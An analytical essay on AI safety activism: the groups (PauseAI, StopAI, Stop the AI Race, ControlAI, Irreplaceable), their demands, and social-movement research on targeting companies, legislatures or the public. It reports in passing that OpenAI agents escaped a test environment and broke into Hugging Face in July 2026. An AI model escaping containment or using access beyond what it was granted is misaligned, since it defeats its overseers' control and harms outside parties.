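# Choosing targets for AI safety activism: companies, legislatures, international summits or the public

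## Who campaigns on AI risk, what they ask for, and who could grant it

AI safety activism is organised pressure to slow, halt or regulate the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It took shape in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of 2026 it had grown from a few open letters into many groups that march on company offices, brief members of parliament, draft bills and sign up voters. The groups mostly agree about the danger but disagree about which people or institutions to target. Some press the frontier companies (activists often say "labs") that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Others appeal to national lawmakers, to the diplomats who negotiate between governments, or to the public.

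### The fear and the race

Campaigners fear that people will lose control of AI. Developers are trying to build systems that outperform people at most work, and some want to go further and build superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Campaigners doubt that anyone knows how to keep such a system serving human purposes. In 2026, much of the worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human involvement, so their abilities could grow faster than people can check them.

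Some of the people building AI share this fear. Evan Hubinger, who heads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, includes his post. His figure is a personal judgement, and there is no agreed way to check it. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it would not be safe to let AI systems design their next generation unsupervised, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. A concrete example of the danger came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

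People who are frightened of AI keep building it, and campaigners attribute this to race dynamics, in which each company or country keeps going because it expects to lose ground if it stops alone. The campaign group PauseAI explains in its *Theory of Change* that the company with the best model can charge far more for it, and that a country in the lead expects strategic and economic power.

Competition between AI companies is usually compared to the prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). With two companies, one that stops while its rival continues falls behind, and one that continues while its rival stops wins. So each continues, though both would prefer that both had stopped. In a game with exactly this structure, a promise to stop is worth little because each side gains by breaking it, and the way out is an outside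 enforcer.

But some company leaders claim a different preference. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 about a collective pause. If he meant it, and his rivals feel the same, the companies face what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each would stop if it could be sure the others would too, but they have no way to be sure. Campaigners have a reason to press the leaders for promises if they believe them, and to go to whoever can compel them if they don't.

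In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI strategists da Rui and Fournes argue that some companies and governments are unaware of the danger, some believe the race is inevitable but would leave it if they saw a joint way out, and some are reckless and will stop only when a treaty binds them. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, has less patience with this account. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

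### The groups

Stop the AI Race, led by former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi, is the group most closely identified with pressing the companies. It is best known for demanding that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he marched in July because this demand was simple and could conceivably be met, and that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. By September the organisers also wanted a global treaty and had asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

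StopAI wants a permanent ban. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) describes it as a non-violent civil resistance group opposed to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), StopAI co-founder Guido Reichstadter met his ally Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and they bonded over direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, StopAI members sat down in front of the company's doors and police arrested four of them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

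PauseAI asks for a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It mainly presses governments, and it recruits the public to help. Its leaders said earlier in 2026 that they had spent under $600,000 in three years and had money only until October. Volunteer sign-ups surged that autumn. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports 681 in the September week when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, compared with about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in. It also counts PauseAI groups in 17 countries. PauseAI US shares the name and the call for a pause, but da Rui and Fournes stress that it is a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach.

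ControlAI concentrates on lawmakers. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* is to write policies against superintelligence, then present them to every relevant person in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and ask each to take a stand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses similar methods. It develops policy proposals for governments and wants an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. But Soares has also spoken outside Anthropic's headquarters, at a March 2026 protest march described in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, so the groups divide the work less strictly than their plans suggest.

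The Future of Life Institute has made demands of both companies and governments. Its open letter of March 2023 asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused (Fortune, 2023). The companies did not comply. In October 2025, a statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is public support and a consensus on safety. You On AI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* treats this as an escalation of the same effort. More recently, the institute has looked for allies outside the AI field. The Verge reported that the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten helped draft the institute's declaration on "pro-human" AI, and in May 2026 the institute signed a letter to Congress on workers' rights (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40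 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026).

Irreplaceable, the newest of the prominent groups, launched in August 2026 and aims at the American public first. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. By October it could organise a walkout across 50 cities and campuses. It sums up its demands as a say, a stake and a slowdown: public decisions about how and where AI is used, a share in the economy it produces, and a stop to systems that threaten human existence. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile account, stresses that the group's public pages name no donors and that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. This is compatible with KQED's account of the founders, but leaves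 open how far the group grew out of the existing AI safety field. Humans in Control (2026), a smaller organisation started in January, has a similar plan to make AI safeguards matter in the 2028 election.

### Four demands

A pause halts the training of more capable general-purpose AI systems until stated safety conditions are met, but leaves existing systems in use. The conditions differ between groups. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months, while PauseAI names no date and would wait for safety and democratic control. StopAI wants a permanent ban, which is not a pause because no finding about safety would end it.

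A conditional pause is a company's public promise to stop developing more capable systems if every other major developer credibly does the same. A chief executive can make that promise alone and immediately, and the company gives up nothing until the others join. This makes it easier to grant than a pause, but also weak, because promises that all depend on one another can go unused for years. Trazzi told reporters in 2025 that he hoped enough public promises would themselves bring about coordination.

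The word "credibly" also raises a practical problem, because somebody has to check. In a passage that Sloan reprints, Anthropic's research institute comes close to meeting the demand. It writes that the company expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so and there were systems to verify this. This is an expectation rather than a commitment, and those systems do not yet exist.

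Binding national regulation is law that companies must obey whether or not their rivals abroad do. ControlAI wants a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on dangerous abilities such as automated AI research and hacking, proof, before a system runs, that it will not use forbidden abilities, and licences for advanced development. Protesters in November 2026 asked for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement. Irreplaceable wants a broad federal package covering jobs and freedoms as well as catastrophic risk. In *Our Plan* it sets itself a deadline of 1 January 2030, which is a serious objection to the plan for anyone who expects superintelligence before then.

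A treaty would bind states and, through them, their companies. Da Rui and Fournes describe the treaty PauseAI wants, which would impose a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with ways to verify it and a standing body to enforce it. ControlAI has the same goal but wants individual countries to legislate first and a treaty to follow from their example. These demands are therefore often stages of one plan, and a group that asks for a treaty may direct all its work at a single parliament.

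### What each target controls

Companies decide what to train, when to stop a training run and what to release, and they can act quickly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for any law. But each company controls only its own actions, and agreements between rivals attract antitrust scrutiny. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that unions of researchers could make such agreements more easily than their employers could.

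A campaign can also target the companies that supply AI developers with chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for large training runs, and TSMC makes them, relying on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three paused, the whole industry would. That seems too strong, since chips already in data centres would keep running, but a halt in supply would limit how fast training could grow.

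Legislatures can require licences, forbid a technique, order inspections, and fine or prosecute a company that disobeys. They can also restrict the building of data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. A law applies to every domestic competitor at once, so no company falls behind the others by obeying. But a legislature has much less power over AI development abroad. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" the economist Christian Catalini asked in July 2026. A legislature can keep a foreign product out of its market, but it cannot inspect a data centre in another country.

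Diplomats can negotiate international rules on which training runs to forbid, who inspects, and what happens after a breach. PauseAI points to the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and notes that a small group of countries often starts such a treaty, frequently at a summit. But diplomats follow their governments' instructions, and what they sign affects companies only when a state enforces it. People also disagree about whether states could check on each other. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) had in mind something like nuclear arms control, while Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* objects that training shows few outward signs, since it needs only data centres with the right hardware.

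The public controls none of this directly, but lawmakers need its votes and companies need its business. Campaigns and companies also draw recruits from it, and those who join the companies may matter more than their numbers suggest. Astral Codex Ten argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to walk out. Marchers in San Francisco in September 2026 called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit.

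### The actor pressed and the actor who decides

A campaign may target a body that cannot grant its demand. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement, which it could do. He also wants it to spend all its money on lobbying for a treaty between two governments, which it cannot sign. And he has urged Californians to phone their governor and ask for a legislative session on the subject. Campaigners ask one actor to influence another because the actor with the power is often out of their reach or unwilling to go first.

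Those with power also ask one another to act. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing themselves, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). President Trump said that autumn that he wanted the companies to police themselves.

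## What research on social movements says about choosing a target

For decades, most sociologists who studied protest assumed that social movements were groups of outsiders making demands of the state, because the state writes the laws and grants the rights and benefits that movements usually want. Researchers call this the political process approach. Someone who accepts this view would expect AI campaigners to target legislatures, but many protest outside company offices.

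Elizabeth Armstrong and Mary Bernstein argued in *Culture, Power, and Institutions* (2008) that the state is only one source of power. Companies, universities, churches and professions also make rules that people have to live by, and shared beliefs about what is normal or respectable constrain people too. A movement can therefore have good reason to target whoever makes the rule it objects to instead of the legislature. Gay activists did this in the early 1970s, when they disrupted meetings of the American Psychiatric Association, which classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. The association dropped the classification in 1973.

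On this theory, the choice of target depends on who makes the rule in each dispute and what could change their minds. The managers of a frontier company are possible targets because they decide what it trains, and so are legislators who could overrule them. The theory alone is not enough to determine which of the two is the better target.

### Whom movements have pressed

*The Targets of Social Movements* (Van Dyke, Soule and Taylor, 2004) checked the older view by examining whom movements addressed at 4,654 protest events in the United States between 1968 and 1975, covering many issues and tactics. Virtually every movement aimed some of its protest at the state, but the share varied considerably. Environmental, peace, international human rights, ethnic and single-policy movements were more likely to appeal to the government. The civil rights, women's, and gay and lesbian movements were more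 likely to address public opinion and institutions outside the state.

This may be because the movements wanted different things. Only a government can end a war, while employers, landlords and neighbours can stop treating people badly without a new law. PauseAI's treaty resembles a peace movement's demand because only governments can sign it. The United States was also fighting in Vietnam for most of the period studied, which gave the peace movement an unusually obvious target. The study records where movements took their demands, but not where they succeeded. Later, *The targets of online protest* (2008) found that online protest also frequently targeted the state, but that a significant portion of it addressed other authorities.

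The choice of target also affects how people protest. *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy* (Walker, Martin and McCarthy, 2008) compares protests against the state with protests against companies and educational institutions, using events reported in the New York Times between 1960 and 1990. A 2006 conference version with the same title reported that a narrower range of groups protested against companies and educational institutions, and that they made fewer kinds of claim. Their tactics, however, were more varied and much less conventional than those used against the state.

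Walker and colleagues explain this by what each target is vulnerable to and how it can respond. A target can repress protest, for example by having people arrested. It can also facilitate protest by giving people an approved way to be heard, or make it routine by requiring permits and agreed routes for marches. Governments have had a lot of practice at all three. People who dislike a bill can write to a legislator, speak at a hearing or vote, but those who dislike a training run have no comparable procedure unless they work for the company or own its shares. Blocking the company's door is one of the few options they have left.

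In AI campaigns, too, tactics tend to vary with the target. StopAI's sit-down and the hunger strikes took place outside company offices, while ControlAI briefs members of parliament. Choosing a target therefore partly determines a group's tactics, and with them the sort of person who will join. Tactics can also influence the choice of target. PauseAI's ban on direct action rules out much of what protesters have historically done to companies, which may be part of why it prefers to press governments.

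The New York Times sample may exaggerate how unruly protest against companies was, because newspapers sometimes report a polite delegation to Congress but not one to a company's head office.

In his introduction to Jasper and Duyvendak's *Players and Arenas* (2015), James Jasper describes politics as a set of arenas, each with its own rules and something at stake. He says that groups try to enter the arenas where their abilities will give them the most advantage. Persuasion matters more in politics and the courts than in markets, where money matters most. By this reasoning, a small group with well-informed members and little money would do better lobbying legislators than organising a consumer boycott. Jasper also warns against treating any organisation as a single mind, because its members disagree about goals and methods, and some may belong to the movement that is pressing it. An AI company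 whose researchers sign petitions for a slowdown is an example.

### When a target gives in

None of this explains why some targets give in and others hold out. Luders (2010) addressed that question in *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, a book about the campaigns against racial segregation in the American South. He thought researchers had focused too much on the movements and too little on the people they were pressuring, and he proposed to explain outcomes by two costs those people face.

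The disruption cost is what a protest costs its target for as long as the target refuses the demand. It includes lost sales, blocked premises and the time that managers spend on the trouble. The concession cost is what it would cost the target to grant the demand, counting the losses that the target merely expects. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses that the model predicts:

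| | Conceding is cheap | Conceding is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Protest costs the target little** | Conformer: goes along with local custom | Resister: holds firm against the demand |
| **Protest costs the target a lot** | Accommodator: grants the demand | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The table does not include the target's beliefs about the issue. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, five weeks of boycotts, sit-ins and marches cost local businesses millions of dollars. Sidney Smyer, a property magnate, then led the city's business elite in pushing for integration. According to Kevin Young's blog, Smyer explained that he was "still a segregationist" but "not a damn fool."

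Smyer was less unusual than he sounds. In the chapter *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders argues that most white Southerners preferred segregation but gained little from it economically or politically, so they would lose little by giving it up. Segregation was therefore much weaker than opinion in the South suggested. Some interests stood to lose a great deal and fought back fiercely, but in most places they failed to build a broad and lasting opposition. AI companies may be the reverse case, with leaders who share some of the campaigners' fears but would lose a great deal by stopping.

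The following example uses invented numbers. Campaigners ask the owner of a clothes shop to drop a brand made in sweatshops. Their boycott costs her $3,000 a week in profit, and she expects it to last 20 weeks if she refuses, so the disruption cost is 20 × $3,000, or $60,000. Dropping the brand would cost her $500 a week for the year it takes to find one that sells as well, so the concession cost is 52 × $500, or $26,000. Because the concession cost is lower, she drops the brand.

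Her decision depends heavily on how long she thinks the boycotters will keep going. If she expects them to lose interest after eight weeks, refusing costs her only $24,000, less than conceding, so she waits. A campaign has to persuade her that it can last about nine weeks.

In *Local Struggles*, Luders stresses that targets consider what third parties will do as well as what the protesters will do. Suppose some customers like the brand, or dislike seeing a shop give in, and would spend another $700 a week elsewhere for the year if the shop conceded. That adds $36,400 to the concession cost, bringing it to $62,400, and even the 20-week boycott would then fail.

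The next example is a frontier company with revenue of $30 billion a year, again an invented figure. Campaigners ask it to stop training more capable systems. They persuade enough customers to leave that it loses 1% of a year's revenue, or $300 million, which would be a remarkable success for a boycott. Blockades, security guards and lost working time cost another $100 million, bringing the disruption cost to $400 million.

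If the company agrees, its existing models will keep selling for a while, but its rivals will release better ones. Suppose it loses 40% of its revenue over the year, or $12 billion, and saves $4 billion in training costs. The concession cost is then $8 billion, twenty times the disruption cost. Even if campaigners drove away a tenth of the company's business, they would do less than half the damage that stopping would. This estimate also leaves out losses to shareholders, who invested expecting the company to keep growing.

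The AI company is so hard to influence because it would be giving up what its customers and investors are paying for, not because it is large. A large retailer could drop one brand as easily as the small shop could, because it has hundreds of others. If the AI company's rivals all stopped on the same day, though, most of the $12 billion loss would disappear.

Campaigners can therefore improve their chances by asking for less, which lowers the concession cost. Turner and De Fazio note that the model has to treat each of a movement's demands separately, because each has its own concession cost. A conditional pause, which costs a company nothing until its rivals join, has a much lower concession cost than an immediate halt.

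Luders means his account to cover politicians as well as businesses, and he says the measure of damage depends on the target. A legislator would count votes and donations. Her concession cost for supporting a halt to AI training might be small even though the companies' cost is enormous, since she loses no customers. It could also be large if the industry spends heavily to defeat her.

Turner and De Fazio tested the model on Northern Ireland, where a civil rights movement in 1968 demanded fair access to public housing and an equal vote in local elections. On 5 October, police with batons charged marchers in Derry in front of television cameras. The coverage increased the pressure on the British government, which pressed the Northern Irish one. On 22 November, Northern Ireland's prime minister, Terence O'Neill, announced a plan to improve housing allocation, create an ombudsman for complaints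 and abolish company votes, but it did not give everyone a vote in local elections.

As the table shows, a half-measure like this is the expected response when protest and concession would both hurt the target badly. This one also split the movement. Moderate groups called a truce, while the student group People's Democracy planned another march. An AI company under serious pressure might well respond the same way, by offering a new safety team or a short delay that satisfies some campaigners and infuriates the others.

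But William Craig, the home affairs minister, did not fit the model. He stood to lose a lot whether he conceded or resisted, so he should have wavered. Instead he opposed the movement, lost his cabinet post because of it, and kept opposing it for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model leaves out emotion and ideology, and that it should include a target's convictions. That seems right, and it matters for AI because a few executives hold very strong views about what they are building. An executive who believes that superintelligence will save humanity might keep going at a heavy loss, while one who is frightened enough might stop even if continuing made financial sense.

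### Why well-regarded companies attract activists

In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) analyzed data on corporate boycotts and found that companies that cultivated a responsible image were more likely to become targets.

Sharon Gilad reviewed an earlier version of the study for Jotwell in 2013. By her account, the researchers tested whether a good reputation protects a company when something goes wrong (the "reputational halo") or attracts trouble (the "reputational liability"). They measured each company's reputation before the boycott and counted its announcements about social responsibility in the preceding six months. Companies with better reputations were more likely to be boycotted, as were those that made more announcements, so the evidence favoured the liability hypothesis.

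King and McDonnell suggest two reasons why activists target reputable companies. A company that advertises its virtue raises expectations, so falling short is more noticeable and does more harm to its image. Activists also use companies as platforms, and a respected company draws more attention to the cause. Slides by Soule (2021) on corporate activism list similar considerations under the choice of target: "Visibility, hypocrisy, receptivity". Receptivity is an important addition because a company that already claims to care may have managers willing to listen, and activists who choose it for that reason are not necessarily accusing it of anything. All three would make Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded developer, a natural choice.

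Gilad, writing for Jotwell, worried that targeting the better companies pushes them to improve while the worst attract less attention and have less reason to change. She also raised the possibility that companies' announcements are a poor guide to their conduct, in which case activists may be good at spotting empty talk. The first concern is serious for AI, because pressure that slows only the most careful company could put less careful ones ahead of it.

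A company that cares about its reputation may respond to a boycott by repairing its image without changing the practice that provoked it. McDonnell studied 221 publicly traded companies that faced publicised boycotts between 1990 and 2005. According to Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*, the highly reputable ones generally increased their charitable giving, by up to 30%. She described this as a defensive reaction to a threat.

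### Pressing one actor to reach another

In *Contention and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2009), Sarah Soule finds that protest campaigns against American companies often target the state as well. This makes sense when a company could change its conduct right away and a government could make the change compulsory. It is therefore quite ordinary for AI campaigners to march on a company to demand a law. According to Soule's 2021 slides, one area researchers still need to explore is how movements influence company behaviour through government regulation.

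In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how citizens whose government ignores or silences them can take their complaint to allies abroad. Those allies press their own governments or international organisations, which then press the citizens' government. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. Argentine human rights groups used it under the military government of the late 1970s. They passed evidence of disappearances to organisations abroad, and the United States cut military aid to Argentina.

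The boomerang pattern works only if the target government wants something from outsiders, such as aid, trade or a good reputation, as Argentina's rulers did. The governments of the United States and China, which have the most say over frontier AI, depend less than most on other countries' goodwill. Activists in a smaller country could still use the pattern against their own government, but it would probably have less effect on Washington or Beijing.

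The best evidence that indirect pressure can work again comes from the civil rights movement. Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, examined how President Kennedy came to pursue major civil rights legislation in 1963, after a timid start. Most of the protests had targeted local businesses such as restaurants, cinemas and hotels, but their largest effect was on the policies of national politicians, which a count of desegregated restaurants would not capture.

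In *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, Banerjee, Young and Schwartz reach a related conclusion about the War on Poverty, President Johnson's anti-poverty programme. They studied how the federal government distributed the programme's money in the South between 1965 and 1968. They argue that disrupting the programme's opponents in business was effective, whereas most scholars and activists, they write, emphasise pressing the government. The movement pressed these businesses because they were obstructing a policy.

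In both studies, the protests damaged someone's trade and gave politicians a reason to want them to end. A small, orderly march outside an AI company does neither, so it would be rash to expect it to have the same effect.

### Whom movements choose, and which choice wins

Most of the research described above explains whom movements choose to press, which is a poor guide to whom they should press. Movements sometimes choose out of habit. Lesley Wood analysed 467 local protests against neoliberal economic policy on five global days of action between 1998 and 2001. Most either targeted global institutions such as the World Trade Organization or named no single institution. Among the local targets, protesters in Africa and Asia most often chose governments, those in Latin America chose banks and stock exchanges, and those in the United States, Canada and Europe chose corporations. Wood attributes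 the differences partly to the forms of protest that each region was already used to. Protesters on each continent probably had not independently worked out which target was most effective.

There is less research on results, and some of it conflicts. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes two ways a boycott can hurt a company: market disruption, which makes it harder for the company to get or use resources, such as by driving away customers, and mediated disruption, which damages its image through the press or another intermediary. King also told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that the boycotts with the most media coverage are the most successful, because they cause larger falls in the share price and are more likely to change the company's behaviour.

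Banerjee and Case (2020) disagree in *The Leverage of Protest*. They built a database of protests against large American corporations from 2005 to 2009 and tested which kinds of disruption helped win concessions. Only market disruption did. Bad publicity and reputational damage gave protesters no leverage.

The two accounts may overlap, because a fall in the share price is a loss to shareholders, so press coverage that causes one also does material harm. Perhaps publicity that embarrasses a company has little effect unless it also costs the company money. If so, news coverage of hunger strikes and marches outside AI companies will not be enough to change what the companies do. King himself has doubts about how long publicity will remain effective. He said that so many groups now target companies that a company might do better to "wait it out".

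Some campaigns against companies have clearly gone well. Ingram's *Trouble in Store* covers 1,599 proposals by Wal-Mart to open new stores between 1998 and 2005. People protested against 563 of them, and 65% of those stores did not open. Wal-Mart opened 1,040 stores in total, which implies that only about a fifth of the stores nobody protested against failed to open. Protest may not explain all of the difference, because people may have protested where a store already looked likely to fail, either because local officials were hostile or because the site was poor. Wal-Mart could also give up one site easily because it had hundreds of others on its list, so this case is much more like the clothes shop than like a halt to training.

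The same difficulty affects almost any comparison of targets, because campaigners tend to pick opponents they think they can beat. If campaigns against companies win more often than campaigns against legislatures, companies may be easier to influence, or campaigners may make easier demands of them. A fair test would make the same demand of two kinds of target and compare the results, but none of these studies does that.

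Winning at one company may not be enough either. In LSE's *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (2016), Forrest Briscoe, Abhinav Gupta and Mark Anner describe their study of an American campus campaign against sweatshops, in which activists pressed some universities and hoped that others would follow. Universities that the activists had not targeted were less likely to follow a win achieved by disruption than one that rested on evidence. For activists who press AI companies one at a time, the disruption that seems best at moving a single company may therefore be worse at getting others to follow.

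## The case for pressing AI companies

Campaigners who press AI companies start from the fact that a handful of executives decide whether the next large training runs go ahead. Any one of them could cancel their own company's run immediately. A federal law stopping these runs would need majorities in both houses of Congress and a president willing to sign it.

Several of these executives have also admitted the danger, so AI campaigners can mostly skip the kind of argument that anti-smoking campaigners had with tobacco companies for decades over whether cigarettes killed people. "It's the lab CEOs themselves that [say] the risk is real," Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race told reporters in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*.

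Protesters can also reach the staff, who walk past them on the way to work. Many employees are worried too, as their July 2026 petition showed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. If enough researchers refused to do the work, the executives' plans would stall. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop advancing AI models for at least K months, which would take effect only if at least N employees at every frontier company in the world signed. If N were 50 and only 49 employees signed at one company, no signatory anywhere would have to stop. The proposal begins with a survey to find out whether employees would sign any version of the pledge.

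The executives' remaining excuse is the usual one, that no company can slow down alone. Under a conditional pause no company would have to, so an executive who won't even promise one needs another reason. In its invitation to a march in March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) reminded Amodei that he had told an audience at Davos he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. The organisers wanted him to help make it possible by saying publicly that Anthropic would stop if the others did.

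### What the protesters asked for

Guido Reichstadter of StopAI began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025. He delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and to do everything in his power to stop the race. Neither demand depended on what Anthropic's rivals did. In a public statement, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he made the same appeal to the company's managers, directors and employees.

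A few days later, Trazzi started a strike outside Google DeepMind in London with a smaller request. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Thubron quotes him asking for slightly less, a statement that Hassabis would not *release* any more frontier models, which would let a company keep training them in private. The later marches asked for a halt to development.

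Trazzi ended his hunger strike after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). A third man, Denys Sheremet, planned to continue outside DeepMind. Reichstadter lasted 30 days. Morgan reports that neither company responded.

Then, in January 2026, Hassabis answered "I think so" when a journalist asked about a collective pause. The organisers counted this as a win, writing in the March invitation that "public pressure works." This claim is hard to check because he was asked four months after the strike, which may or may not have prompted the question. The organisers also acknowledged that Hassabis had called international coordination a key bottleneck, which no company can remove by itself.

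On 21 March 2026 they marched from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI with the same request for Amodei, Altman and Musk. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, noted that Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. He expected about 140 people and afterwards claimed nearly 200. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a less favourable account, putting the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white.

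The next march, on 11 July, went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trazzi expected about 200 people and 13 groups. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives no exact figure, while Financial Express puts the crowd at about 400. Some protesters then kept going back to Anthropic. They planned to be there every day until the company met their demands, according to the Los Angeles Times article *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026).

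The request hardly changed between March and July, although Trazzi hardened his wording. In March he announced that the marchers would ask chief executives for "statements on whether they would stop". In July he wanted commitments, and pointed out that an executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to anything.

Trazzi's aims seem to have changed more than his demand did. In March he wrote almost entirely about what three chief executives might say. In July his reasons for marching included Transformer's article, which argues that AI safety needs a much broader base because politicians respond to what they think their constituents want. He also passed on an estimate by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that about half the participants were AI safety people and half were members of groups like those that oppose data centres. By then he was evidently trying to make AI matter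 in politics as well as to persuade chief executives. By September, Amodei and Altman had themselves called for government intervention, so persuading them was no longer enough. The federal government had not answered, and Trazzi led a march to City Hall.

On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, protesters gathered outside its office, and Sydney von Arx of the group Ban RSI called for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement. About three dozen people from two groups were there by 11:00, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which relays The Guardian's report. IBTimes UK gives a figure of more than 100, perhaps because others came later. StopAI then blocked the entrance, which led to four arrests. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its share sale that week, so the blockade is unlikely to have done it any noticeable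 harm.

Elliot Callender, who is 22, began his hunger strike outside the same building a few days later and was still there on 2 December. He said he would leave if any one of eight conditions was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them, and Anthropic could meet only two on its own. It could halt all its AI research and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, or it could put a warning on every product under the heading "AI might kill everyone". The warning would cost far less, and Anthropic has already told investors much the same thing in its prospectus.

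Callender expects the pressure to come from publicity. He told followers it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days, Tom's Hardware reports. Banerjee and Case found that bad publicity gave protesters no leverage over large corporations, which is a reason to doubt that it will here. Callender has also set limits on how far he will let his health decline, which is sensible but gives the executives less reason to fear that he will die.

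### Stopping now or stopping together

StopAI thinks a company should stop without waiting for its rivals. At a protest outside OpenAI in February 2025, its members demanded that the company shut down and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence. According to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, one member argued that the developers had no proof such a system would stay safe forever, and that without proof "they should never build it". Police arrested three people for trespassing.

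The best argument for this demand is moral. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," Reichstadter told Futurism, since they are knowingly endangering other people's lives. A driver who speeds past a school can't excuse himself by saying that everyone else is speeding. Stop the AI Race asks only for a conditional pause, which would let each company continue for as long as any other does, and StopAI sees no reason to allow that.

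But OpenAI would have to give up its whole business to satisfy StopAI, and sit-ins can't do it nearly as much harm as that would. If one company did shut down, its researchers and customers would presumably go to its rivals. Reichstadter replies that Anthropic should also work to stop the race, not simply leave the field. But he asks for the sacrifice first and the coordination afterwards, which is the least attractive order for executives who say they fear losing ground.

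Trazzi's version is much easier for companies to grant, but it might achieve nothing. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each promise to stop once the other three have stopped. All four can go on training forever without breaking their promises, because nobody has gone first. The promises take effect only if somebody sets a common date, or if each company counts the others' promises as enough. The independent auditors that Stop The AI Race asks for would catch a company that cheated during a pause, but they would not get the pause started.

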